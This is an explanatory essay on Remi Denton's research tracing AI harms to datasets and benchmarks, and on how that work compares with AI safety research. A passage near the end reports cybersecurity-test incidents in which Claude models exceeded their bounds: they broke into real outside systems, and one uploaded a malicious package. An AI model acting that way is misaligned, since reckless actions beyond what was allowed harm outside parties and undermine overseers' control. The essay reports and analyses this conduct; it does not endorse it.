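# How Remi (Emily) Denton's research on data and harm relates to AI safety

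## Who is Remi Denton, and how does their work trace AI harm to data?

Remi Denton is a computer scientist at Google who studies how people make the datasets behind AI systems and whom those systems harm. Denton uses they/them pronouns, and their earlier papers carry the name Emily Denton. They earned a doctorate in machine learning at New York University's Courant Institute, where, according to a biography from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, they worked on models that generate images and video. At Google they joined the Ethical AI team that Timnit Gebru co-led, and they were still on it in April 2021, according to Caltech's announcement of *A Fireside Chat with Emily Denton* (2021). They are now a staff research scientist in Google's Technology, AI, Society and Culture team, and Google Research's *Remi Denton* page lists their publications up to 2026.

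Most of this work belongs to AI ethics, which here means research on the harms AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. AI safety here means research on misalignment (when an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend), dangerous misuse, and catastrophic risk (the risk of very large-scale harm, up to human extinction). Both fields mostly study machine learning systems, which learn patterns from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote.

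Those examples are the training data. They often have labels, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat, and the people who attach or check the labels are called annotators. Engineers then try the system on separate examples, the test data, to see how well it has learned. A benchmark is a dataset and a scoring rule that a research community uses to compare AI systems. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) explain in *Lines of Sight*, an essay for the magazine *Logic*, that if every cat in the training and test data is indoors, a cat detector can score very well and still miss a cat in the yard.

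Their more serious example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona in March 2018 when a self-driving Uber car hit and killed her. Investigators found that the software did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The five authors point out that test data with few jaywalkers would have given a poor estimate of how such a car behaves on a real street. This is a sound illustration, but they do not show that Uber's test data had this gap.

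### Datasets as infrastructure

At a machine learning workshop the same year, Denton, Hanna and four colleagues (2020) argued in *Bringing the People Back In* that researchers had looked closely at the contents of datasets but much less at who made them, under what conditions and with what values. A common explanation at the time was that AI systems fail women, people of colour, LGBTQ+ people, disabled people and the poor because the training data contains too few of them or ties them to the wrong labels. Denton and colleagues accepted that this happens but thought the explanation was incomplete.

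Their argument starts by treating datasets as infrastructure, a term they borrow from scholars who study the tools and concepts on which other work rests. Infrastructure goes unnoticed when it works, although it may be glaring to the people it fails. A labelled dataset fixes the categories a model can use, and therefore who or what the model can recognise. A benchmark that everyone reports on comes to define progress in its subfield. Like the biologist's fruit fly, it can also become a stand-in for messier things because it is cheap, available and easy to handle. And because AI researchers move between universities and companies, the habits they form on public datasets end up in commercial products.

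The authors then describe naturalisation, the process by which people come to treat a widely used dataset as neutral and forget the choices its makers made. Those choices include which categories to use, where to find examples and what to tell annotators. Once the dataset works smoothly, few users have any reason to ask about them. The authors see the same forgetting in the training of engineers, since machine learning textbooks devote little or no space to where data comes from.

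As a remedy they propose dataset genealogy: a history of how a dataset came to be made, by whom, under what conditions and with what assumptions. They take the method from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who traced how practices that look natural took shape over time. Transparency alone would not satisfy them, because seeing inside a system is of little use to people who have no means of changing it. They want outsiders to be able to contest a dataset, and knowing that its makers could have chosen otherwise is where a challenge begins. They set out four research questions, each with its own method:

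1. How do dataset developers describe and justify their decisions? The authors proposed to read datasets, and the papers that announce them, as texts.
2. What are the histories of benchmark datasets, and what circumstances shaped them? This calls for close study of a handful of influential datasets, with interviews of their creators and of others who worked on them.
3. How do benchmarks become authoritative, and how does that affect research? Here the evidence would be citation patterns and the networks of institutions around a dataset.
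4. What work practices, norms and routines now govern the collection, curation and annotation of data? The authors planned to observe computer science laboratories in places such as Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal, because many of the negotiations behind a dataset leave no written record.

This is a research plan, and it relies largely on other people's studies for its claim that makers' choices go unnoticed over time. Geiger and colleagues, for example, examined more than a hundred papers analysing Twitter data and found no consistent practice for documenting how the data had been collected and labelled. The fuller test of the method was a history of the ImageNet dataset.

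### ImageNet as the worked example

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students built to teach computers to recognise objects. Hanna and colleagues describe its history as a series of choices, several of which depended on what happened to be available.

The categories came from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller had developed in the 1980s. WordNet arranges nouns in a tree, so that "chair" falls under "seat" and "seat" under "furniture". Li learned of it in 2007 from Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist at Princeton whose own team had tried to attach a picture to every word but gave up because the task was too big. Li's group collected photographs by entering WordNet's nouns into search engines, and took more from sites such as Flickr using scripts that got around the sites' defences against bulk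 copying. To check that the pictures matched their categories, the group hired workers around the world through Mechanical Turk, a service for small paid tasks that Amazon had launched only in 2005.

ImageNet grew to fourteen million images in about twenty thousand categories. The essay dates this to 2009, but according to the version history in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024), the 2009 announcement described 3.2 million images, and the full set of 14,197,087 came out in autumn 2011. Few people used it at first, so Li's team started an annual competition in 2010 to attract interest. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by a large margin, which put neural networks back at the centre of AI. Researchers went on to treat ImageNet scores as a measure of progress in computer vision generally.

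WordNet's nouns include thousands of words for kinds of people, and some of those words are slurs, which ImageNet inherited along with the rest. The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen showed this with ImageNet Roulette, a website where visitors could upload a photograph and see how a model trained on ImageNet data labelled them. It labelled the *Guardian* journalist Julia Carrie Wong with an ethnic slur. It gave Jamal Jordan, a video editor at the *New York Times*, a string of archaic racial terms whichever picture he uploaded.

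This is a very clear case of tracing harm to data, because the offensive words can be followed from WordNet to ImageNet to the screen. It is harder to say how far the harm spread. Crawford and Paglen built the site to expose the labels, and the 1,000-category subset used in the competition has only three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player, so a model trained on that subset could not have produced the slurs. But Hanna and colleagues report that Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found WordNet's categories in several other public benchmarks, after which MIT withdrew one of them, Tiny Images.

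The academic version of the history followed a year later. In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (2021), Denton, Hanna, Amironesei, Andrew Smart and Nicole analysed the main texts around ImageNet's creation and impact. They found three themes underlying assumptions about ImageNet and other large vision datasets: accumulating ever more data, constructing meaning computationally, and making certain kinds of data labour invisible. The work done by Mechanical Turk workers is an obvious example of such labour. Analysing texts can show what a field took for granted, but not how much any one assumption contributed to a later harm.

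### Why more data is not enough

Hanna and colleagues recount a dispute over whether collecting more examples is enough to fix a system that fails a group underrepresented in its training data. A model that sharpened blurred photographs of faces had turned the faces white, and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the data. Gebru replied that AI systems worsen racial inequality in ways that better data collection alone cannot repair.

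Denton and colleagues side with Gebru, partly because collecting data can itself do harm. IBM tried to make a face dataset more diverse by taking millions of Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. Denton and colleagues add that gathering more data from communities already under heavy surveillance exposes them further, which they call a visibility trap. Defining fairness as having enough data also gives power to the companies that already hold the most data, since only they can then provide fairness. And adding photographs doesn't fix a bad category, such as a slur used as a label.

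More data can help, and Denton and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The indoor cat detector, for example, needs some pictures of yards. Denton and colleagues grant that balanced representation plays a real part in meeting technical definitions of fairness, but they dispute that it is enough.

Another remedy is to clean the dataset, and Luccioni and Crawford provide evidence on this that the earlier papers lacked. After the criticism, ImageNet's creators reviewed its 2,832 categories of people. They removed 1,593 as potentially offensive and 1,081 as impossible to judge from a picture, leaving 158, and released the reduced version in 2021. Luccioni and Crawford then checked 65 models trained on ImageNet in a popular public library of vision models. Only one used the cleaned version, although developers had trained 20 of the 65 since its release. Of the others, 24 used the 2011 version, which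 the official website no longer offers, and 38 used unofficial copies that Google or Microsoft had made for themselves.

That looks a good deal like naturalisation, because the field kept using choices that the makers themselves had publicly withdrawn. But the count does not show why researchers kept using them, and convenience may explain as much as forgetting does. A public library also does not show what companies use in their products.

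Luccioni and Crawford also found that the cleaning had missed 25,593 images from the deleted categories, which survived under other labels. A picture once filed under "cover girl", for example, now appeared under "G-string". The category "rapper" held only pictures of Black men. Nobody in the photographs had agreed to be included. Their deeper objection is to what they call automated essentialism, the assumption that a photograph can show what a person is. "Stranger" and "grandma" describe a person's relation to somebody else, which an image cannot show. If Luccioni and Crawford are right, these categories were a mistake from the start, and adding pictures or removing offensive words would not fix them.

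### Five kinds of harm

ImageNet's labels insult people, but AI systems do harm in other ways too. Gebru and Denton (2024), in *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision*, a book-length survey, sort the harms of computer vision with a scheme from Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. "Sociotechnical" means concerning a technology together with the people, institutions and power relations around it. Shelby and colleagues built the scheme from 172 articles and frameworks that discuss algorithmic harm. Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, with Denton among the authors, later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The five kinds are these:

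- **Representational harm** comes from depicting a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or from leaving it out. Shelby and colleagues quote a woman planning her marriage who searched for "lesbian wedding" and kept getting pictures of straight ones.
- **Allocative harm** occurs when a system withholds opportunities, information or resources from a marginalised group, as when hiring software ranks men's résumés above everyone else's.
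- **Quality-of-service harm** occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. Hanna and colleagues mention facial verification checks that locked transgender drivers out of Uber.
- **Interpersonal harm** arises when technology damages relations between people or communities. A respondent to the survey by Ungless and colleagues imagined someone asking a chatbot how to spot a closeted trans woman.
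- **Social-system harm** affects society at large, for instance by spreading misinformation or widening inequality. Several participants told Ungless and colleagues about a "ghost statistic" that puts the life expectancy of trans women of colour at 35, which a chatbot might repeat to a frightened reader.

The interpersonal and social-system examples are harms that participants feared, not recorded incidents. Gebru and Denton acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, a driver whom the app fails to recognise gets poor service and loses the day's income.

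In this scheme, Gebru and Denton's account of harm extends beyond data. They think the usual tools of machine learning fairness, which mostly compare how a model treats different groups, catch only a narrow part of the harm. Changing a dataset can reduce some harms. For example, removing hate speech from a collection of image captions lowers the risk that a model will produce hateful captions. But surveillance drives much of the market for computer vision, and a face recogniser that worked equally well on everybody would be a better surveillance tool. For such harms, they turn to collective action, whistleblowing, funding from outside the military and large corporations, and the option of not building a system at all.

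### Asking the people whom the systems depict

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme mostly reflects academic and Eurocentric writing, and that people who suffer a harm may describe it differently from scholars. In two later studies, Denton and co-authors consulted people who had suffered harm directly.

*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups with 25 disabled people about text-to-image generators, which produce a picture from a written prompt. The team found that the generators repeatedly reduced each disability to a stock type, often one that matched a common stereotype. Participants also disliked having to write elaborate prompts to get a reasonable variety of people. They suggested that a generator should offer several differing images for each prompt and display the prompt alongside them. Participants disagreed on some points,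 and the team discusses the trade-offs between their views.

The 25 focus-group participants could explain what was wrong with an image but could not establish how often the problem appears, which later studies have partly measured. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) extended the focus-group study with an automated count of what generated images contain. For the prompt "a person with a disability", nearly 100 per cent of the images showed a wheelchair, and for "chronic illness" the model often drew people in hospital beds with their faces covered. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which four popular generators disproportionately showed disabled people as wheelchair users, elderly and sad. *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran, Denton and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern for nationality. Across depictions of 135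 nationalities, stereotyped attributes were three times as likely as other attributes to appear in images of the corresponding group.

The study by Ungless and colleagues is larger and concerns text. The researchers wanted trans and nonbinary people to draw up a list of harmful chatbot behaviours specific enough to test for. They first read earlier research, tried prompts on models, looked through an online forum and examined real conversations between users and chatbots. They then surveyed 120 trans and nonbinary people in the United States and ran five workshops with 20 experts from the community. Each workshop group sorted the harms in its own way, and the researchers merged the results under the five headings of Shelby and colleagues.

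Representational harms made up more than half of the behaviours on the final list. For example, participants objected to stories in which a character's transition is the whole plot. Of the 104 people who answered a question about this, 59 thought transition should be the explicit focus less than half the time, and only five wanted it more often than that. Participants also worried about chatbots that present trans people's rights as an open debate, give unsafe medical advice, or go along with a user's slurs.

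Ungless and colleagues separate harms that a single answer can do from harms that appear only across many answers. A slur does the first kind of harm. A story about a thin transgender character is harmless by itself, but nearly all the models they tested almost never wrote about a fat one. An individual user would be unlikely to notice this pattern, and checking answers one at a time would also miss it.

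They tested the list on five models with 972 creative-writing prompts covering seven of the behaviours. ChatGPT and the open model Olmo were the most likely to present trans and nonbinary people as inspirational merely for living their lives. Only ChatGPT refused significantly more often when a prompt mentioned transgender people. The researchers rightly call this a toy example. Gemini Pro, one of the five models tested, also graded the answers, and human annotators checked about 2 per cent of its grades.

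Unlike the ImageNet history, neither study traces a harm to a particular dataset, because the participants judged the systems' outputs and the researchers did not inspect the training data. Some participants did blame the data. One survey respondent remarked that much of the online writing about trans people is by people who are not trans. Others suggested different causes, including a workshop expert who thought that chatbots echo a user's hostility because developers train them to be helpful and agreeable. When the researchers asked one model for a story about two transgender women, it declined on the grounds that it should not produce sexually suggestive material. The association between transgender women and sex may well come from the training data, while the refusal seems to come from a safeguard, but the study was not designed to separate these two causes.

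## How does this account of harm differ from concern about misalignment and catastrophe?

Denton does not seem to have commented publicly on misalignment or human extinction. Their Google Research publication list includes nothing on either subject, and a talk they gave at Princeton CITP was about datasets and the social organisation of machine learning. A 2021 benchmarks paper they co-wrote sets aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of work. Any comparison with AI safety therefore has to rest on their research.

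Denton's collaborators have been more outspoken, but their opinions are not evidence of Denton's. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have argued in an article that the ideologies behind the pursuit of AGI descend from eugenics. Gebru and Denton cite that article, but citing it does not mean endorsing it. Alex Hanna co-hosts the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 with the linguist Emily M. Bender (not Emily Denton). The podcast referred in November 2026 to "'AI safety' grifters".

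In the lecture slides *Data, Power, and AI Ethics*, Denton quotes an enthusiastic description of an office that senses a worker's mood and adjusts the lighting. Denton asks who would benefit, then quotes a second version in which the employer uses the lights to interfere with workers' melatonin and get more work out of them. Like catastrophe, this harm lies in the future. But researchers who worry about misalignment fear a system that doesn't do what its owner wants, while here the system does exactly what the employer wants and the danger comes from the employer.

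### Five differences

The table compares the two approaches on five points. Each entry describes a tendency, and there are exceptions to all of them.

| | Denton's research | Research on misalignment and catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| When harm occurs | Mostly now, in systems people already use | Mostly later, as systems become more capable |
| What causes it | Choices about data and design, made within unequal institutions | Badly specified aims, weak oversight, dangerous misuse |
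| Who suffers it | Particular groups, often already marginalised | Potentially everyone |
| What counts as evidence | Histories of datasets, testimony, tests of outputs | Experiments on models, forecasts, theoretical argument |
| What the remedy is | Better data practices, more power for affected people, sometimes not building | Technical safeguards, testing and oversight, sometimes a pause |

The slides illustrate the difference over causes with predictive policing, software used to predict where crime will happen. One slide compares drug arrests by the Oakland police with an estimate, based on a national survey, of where drug users live. Software trained on the arrests will learn where the police have been making them. A safety researcher could call this a badly specified objective, because the developers wanted to predict crime but trained the system on arrests. Denton looks further back,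 to the discriminatory policing that produced the records. A better measure of crime would fix the objective, but it would help less if the problem is the policing, because the same police force would be using the software. Roytburg and Miller (2025) draw much the same contrast between the two fields in general in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

The angriest arguments are about who suffers. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has said that other problems with AI won't matter once everyone is extinct. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, reply that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and that racism against Black people already is one. That is a fair objection to reserving the word "catastrophe" for extinction, but it doesn't affect how likely extinction is.

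The two fields' remedies overlap more than the table suggests. Roytburg and Miller point to broad support in 2023 for a moratorium on AI research as common ground. However, the moratorium concerned how powerful a system is, while Gebru and Denton's case for not building some systems mainly concerns what they are for. A limit on power would allow a small face recogniser that helps police follow people, even though its purpose would be a reason not to build it. But Gebru and Denton also recommend small systems designed for a specific task, and if the field followed this advice, it would build fewer of the general-purpose models that worry safety researchers.

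### The death of Elaine Herzberg under both accounts

Both accounts can explain the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg. According to Hanna and colleagues, the car was travelling at 38 miles per hour, and its sensors detected something in the road six seconds before the collision. The software labelled Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never as a pedestrian about to cross the car's path.

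An early technical agenda for AI safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, offers one way to analyse this. Roytburg and Miller list its five problems:

- negative side effects of what a system does
- reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how people score it
- scalable oversight, or supervising systems whose work is hard to check
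- safe exploration, or trying new actions without doing damage
- robustness to distributional shift, or coping with conditions unlike those in training

Herzberg's death falls under the last of these. On this view, the car met a situation its training had not prepared it for, and it should have detected its uncertainty from the changing labels and slowed down. This remedy is attractive because it doesn't require engineers to foresee every kind of person who might be in the road.

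Hanna and colleagues ask instead why the developers had not prepared the car for someone crossing there. People decided which road users the software should recognise and which situations to test, and they left out cases like Herzberg's. The investigators' finding about jaywalkers fits this reading well, whether the omission was in the data or elsewhere in the design.

The two explanations are compatible. A car that braked whenever its predictions were uncertain might have saved Herzberg even though its designers had forgotten about jaywalkers. But somebody still has to decide how cautious the car should be, and whether to allow it on public roads before it can recognise jaywalkers. Neither explanation requires misalignment in the strict sense, because nothing suggests that the car was pursuing an aim its developers had not intended.

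### How far apart the two fields are

Three recent studies have tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are. Roytburg and Miller examined who works with whom on 6,442 safety or ethics papers, which they selected with keywords and a language model from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two such papers, they found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within the same field.

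The divide may be less stark than that figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller classed 51 per cent of these authors as mixed because their work matched keywords from both fields. They also report that 58 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between the fields run through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors, and conclude that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of that concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. More convincing evidence of a divide is that only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics author are within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected by chance. The study excluded preprints, which safety researchers use heavily, and co-authorship does not show whether researchers read each other's work.

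Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the websites of laboratories and researchers. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper on how seriously it engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields' ideas. It rated 95.4 per cent of papers low on both. Of the other 163, 59 engaged seriously with the other field and connected its problems with their own, while 32 rejected the other field's framing. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject it. None of the 59 papers that connected the two fields' problems dealt with robustness, the problem under which a safety researcher would classify Herzberg's death.

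Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores can't show that it is deliberate. A paper on the internal workings of a language model may have no reason to mention discrimination in hiring. There was also only limited agreement at first between the researchers' scores and those of the model that scored the papers. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons in disputed cases and changed some of their own scores.

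In the largest study, Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Silva and Oduro found that 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics. Only 11 per cent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central.

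The results about harm partly follow from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. Each paper could go into only one class: ethics if it was mainly about harms to people and groups, or safety if it was mainly about the dangers of highly capable systems. A paper mainly about racial discrimination therefore counts as ethics almost automatically. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that these definitions are their main design decision, and they argue in part that institutions draw the same boundary. The finding about automated metrics is more reliable because neither definition mentions methods. It also shows a real contrast with Denton's work, where much of the evidence comes from focus groups and workshops.

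### Does catastrophic risk distract from present harm?

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. Critics of AI safety often say that attention to remote catastrophes diverts money, talent and concern from people whom AI is already harming, and the experiments tested this claim only for public concern.

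This is good evidence against one version of the complaint, at least over the short term. But the experiments did not measure research grants, jobs or lawmakers' time, for which causes are more likely to compete. The growth in safety papers that Silva and Oduro found also doesn't show whether safety is displacing ethics research. The number of papers in their collection rose from 6,946 in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025, so safety could gain a larger share without ethics research shrinking.

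Silva and Oduro have a stronger case about the frameworks in which AI companies say when they will add safeguards to a model. These frameworks mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most set no threshold for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. The omission shows what companies have chosen to treat as a safety matter, but it doesn't show that they would have done more about discrimination if nobody had worried about extinction.

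The case for working on catastrophe early is that people may not get a chance to learn from it. Denton's methods depend on somebody noticing and describing a harm so that others can trace its causes and perhaps repair the system. Nobody could do that after an extinction, so preparation for the worst harms has to begin before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of human extinction from AI is "not zero", that it would be irresponsible not to talk about it, and that any more exact figure would be a guess. A small chance of extinction justifies some research, but a funder can't work out from it how much to spend on that research rather than on harms that people can already document.

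Some safety researchers think they already have evidence to work with. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that problems should become visible before they are catastrophic. He thinks researchers can already make progress on overseeing superhuman systems and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The interview also covers the important objection that success in aligning today's models is not strong evidence about superhuman ones.

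Safety researchers also object that ethics research's calls for justice or inclusion can be too general for an engineer to act on. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. The criticism does not apply to some of Denton's work. For instance, Google Research's summary of the study of trans and nonbinary people describes a toolkit that gives developers suggested tests for the harms participants identified. The criticism applies more to Gebru and Denton's proposals for collective action and independent funding, but they address these to workers and institutions, so it would be odd to expect the proposals to specify a change to a model.

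In the AlgorithmWatch position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) hold a middle view. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they want public debate to focus on who is accountable for AI, not on AGI. That seems easier to defend than dismissing long-term risk altogether, but it leaves open who should prepare for dangers that have not yet appeared.

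### Where the contrast of present and future breaks down

Safety researchers had begun borrowing terms from the other field before 2026. The research agenda *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes all large language models as sociotechnical systems and holds that nobody can make them safe without treating them that way.

Incidents since then suggest that misalignment is already a problem. By September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged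 the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour.

These incidents were nowhere near a catastrophe, and Anthropic was assessing its own models. But researchers can now study misalignment from events outside the laboratory, much as Denton's field studies discrimination. Both the models and people contributed to the incidents. The models disregarded warning signs, and people had set up the test wrongly and given the models false information about it. Better-aligned models might have stopped when they saw the signs. A genealogy of the tests, like the ones Denton and colleagues proposed for datasets, would help explain why the models had the opportunity to do damage.

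### Harm that better data would not prevent

Denton's recent work also complicates the comparison by tracing some consequences to the technology itself. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) criticise comparisons of generative AI with the printing press or electricity for not specifying which property the technologies share. They distinguish structural consequences, which follow from a technology's mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on what people do with it. The printing press, for example, made thousands of identical copies possible wherever anyone used it, but it helped to divide the Catholic Church only because of other conditions, such as translations into local languages and protection by local princes.

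Qadri and colleagues apply the distinction to how people find information. An index or search engine points to a source that the reader can consult. A language model breaks text into fragments during training, learns which fragments tend to follow which, and generates a probable answer from patterns across all of it. The researchers therefore regard the loss of a traceable source as structural. Having the model look up documents before it answers reduces the problem, but they argue that this does not remove it, because the reader still sees a reworked version of those documents. They make a similar argument about encyclopaedias, where a reader can challenge an entry's named author. A model's answer has no such author and reflects what was common in its training text.

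More representative training data would not solve either problem. Qadri and colleagues suggest changing the design, for example by limiting a model to searching and summarising a fixed collection that people can audit. This attention to how a system works brings Denton closer to technical AI safety, but the harm is still to people's ability to find and judge knowledge, and a system can cause it without pursuing an unintended aim. The paper is theoretical and offers no experimental evidence for its claim that chatbots turn readers into passive recipients of answers.

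Qadri and colleagues warn that the defaults of generative AI are still choices, and that people will stop noticing them as the technology becomes infrastructure. This extends the idea of naturalisation from datasets to a whole technology. They also concede that the line between structural and contingent effects is open to dispute. A model's opacity may follow inevitably from statistical learning at huge scale, or it may persist because companies have not published their training data or invested enough in interpretability. If lack of investment is the main reason, safety researchers who work on interpretability could help reduce a harm that Qadri and colleagues provisionally treat as structural.

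## Do the two approaches agree on what an AI test can show?

If a school tests arithmetic with problems written in long English sentences, a pupil who is good at sums but still learning English will do badly, because the test partly measures reading. The pupil may get the same mark every time, but that mark is a poor guide to their arithmetic. The test has low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures.

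Researchers in both AI ethics and AI safety worry about what an AI test can show. On the ethics side, the main paper Denton co-wrote is *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily M. Bender, Amandalynne Paullada and Alex Hanna. They argue that no finite dataset can measure a "general" ability, such as understanding images or language. The title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

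The five authors set AGI aside and challenge the narrower claim that a system has a general skill, such as vision, in any setting. They think this claim has to be examined first. They accept that benchmarks are useful for comparing methods on a well-defined task. Their two cases are ImageNet and GLUE. GLUE is a set of English-language tests in which a model may have to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another.

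### The argument against general benchmarks

Raji and colleagues first argue that the makers of a test of a general ability should pick its tasks systematically or derive them from a theory of that ability. They find that makers mostly used what was easy to get. ImageNet's categories, borrowed from WordNet, range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped those with licensing problems or awkward formats and those that models could already do too well. The eight or nine remaining tasks did not systematically cover the skills that understanding a language requires. For example, none tested how context changes what a speaker means. The tasks also mixed knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, so a score could not separate the two.

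The next premise is that a benchmark takes data out of context. Raji and colleagues cite a study of the 2011 version of ImageNet in which 45 per cent of the images came from the United States and about 1 per cent each from China and India. Another study found that searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of a wedding or a spice. GLUE covers only English, mostly American English, but people treat its scores as a measure of "language understanding".

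*Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), an earlier survey that Denton co-wrote, gives a more troubling example. Researchers have used the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset thousands of times as a practice exercise in classification. The historian Joanna Radin traced its origins and found that taking part in the research had not significantly reduced diabetes or obesity in the community that supplied the data, a fact nobody could learn from an accuracy score.

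The last premise concerns how researchers and companies use the scores. Once researchers treat a benchmark as a measure of a general ability, they can start pursuing higher scores for their own sake. In the 1960s, for instance, chess drew AI researchers towards methods that search many moves ahead, and they neglected other problems. Averages also hide what matters in a particular use. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff pointed out that 80 per cent accuracy may be fine for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. Companies also use scores as advertising. In January 2021 Microsoft called its model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, "an important milestone toward general AI".

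Misused scores do more damage when a whole field relies on a few benchmarks. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster found that between 2015 and 2020, machine learning researchers working on the same task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, and more than half of all uses were of datasets from just twelve institutions. Similarly, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the most popular 10 per cent of language datasets, and the most popular 5 per cent in computer vision, appeared in as many papers as all the other datasets in their field together. Some concentration is useful, because researchers can't compare methods without shared tests. But it also means that a handful of institutions choose much of what the field counts as progress.

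The argument is weakest where it relies on benchmarks being finite. Every exam is finite, yet an examiner can learn something from a driving test on a few streets about how a person will drive on others. The sample has to represent the wider set of situations, and there is strong evidence that ImageNet and GLUE do not. But Raji and colleagues also say that improving or expanding such benchmarks would not help, any more than adding rooms would complete Grover's museum. Two badly chosen samples don't establish that. It would also have to be true that nobody can define the full range of situations to sample from, which is plausible for "language understanding" but less so for a narrower skill.

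### What later progress changes

AI systems can now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical statements left open for decades. This is evidence of broad ability that doesn't depend on a benchmark score. The people who need a program can tell whether it works, a computer can check a proof, and no developer could have put the answer to an open problem in the training data.

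The progress weakens Raji and colleagues' premise about arbitrary tasks, but it does not refute them, because they did not say that such systems were impossible. They themselves say that deep learning could not have taken off without ImageNet, and that the strength of BERT, an influential early language model, first became clear on GLUE. Researchers spent years trying to raise scores on these odd collections of tasks, and the field ended up with systems that can do a great many things. The scores probably carried some information about general progress, although much of that progress came from computing power and data. The progress also counts against a warning they repeat from other researchers, that learning from text alone is a limited route to understanding, though more for mathematics and programming than for social situations.

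The other two premises still hold. Proving a famous conjecture is not evidence that a model describes disabled people accurately or that its test data came from more than a few countries. A high score is still not a good reason to let a model handle benefit claims. Results on a single fixed dataset still can't establish that a system is broadly capable, but results on many different tests, together with achievements outside them, can support that claim.

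### The same doubts within AI safety

Safety research relies heavily on automated measures, as Silva and Oduro's count of papers showed, and governments are starting to rely on them too. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, and sorted the criticisms into nine kinds of problem, including poor documentation, weak construct validity and the gaming of results. All seven authors work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and they adapt their definition of a benchmark from Raji and colleagues.

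Eriksson and colleagues looked for papers whose main subject was the failings of benchmarks, so their review cannot show how common those failings are. It does show that doubts about benchmarks have spread well beyond Denton's circle, since almost 55 per cent of the papers date from 2023 or later. They also cite a finding that is especially awkward for safety researchers. Scores on many safety benchmarks closely track a model's general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. The same finding supports the case that scores on different tests have something general in common, so a test that measures safety poorly can still be a fair measure of capability.

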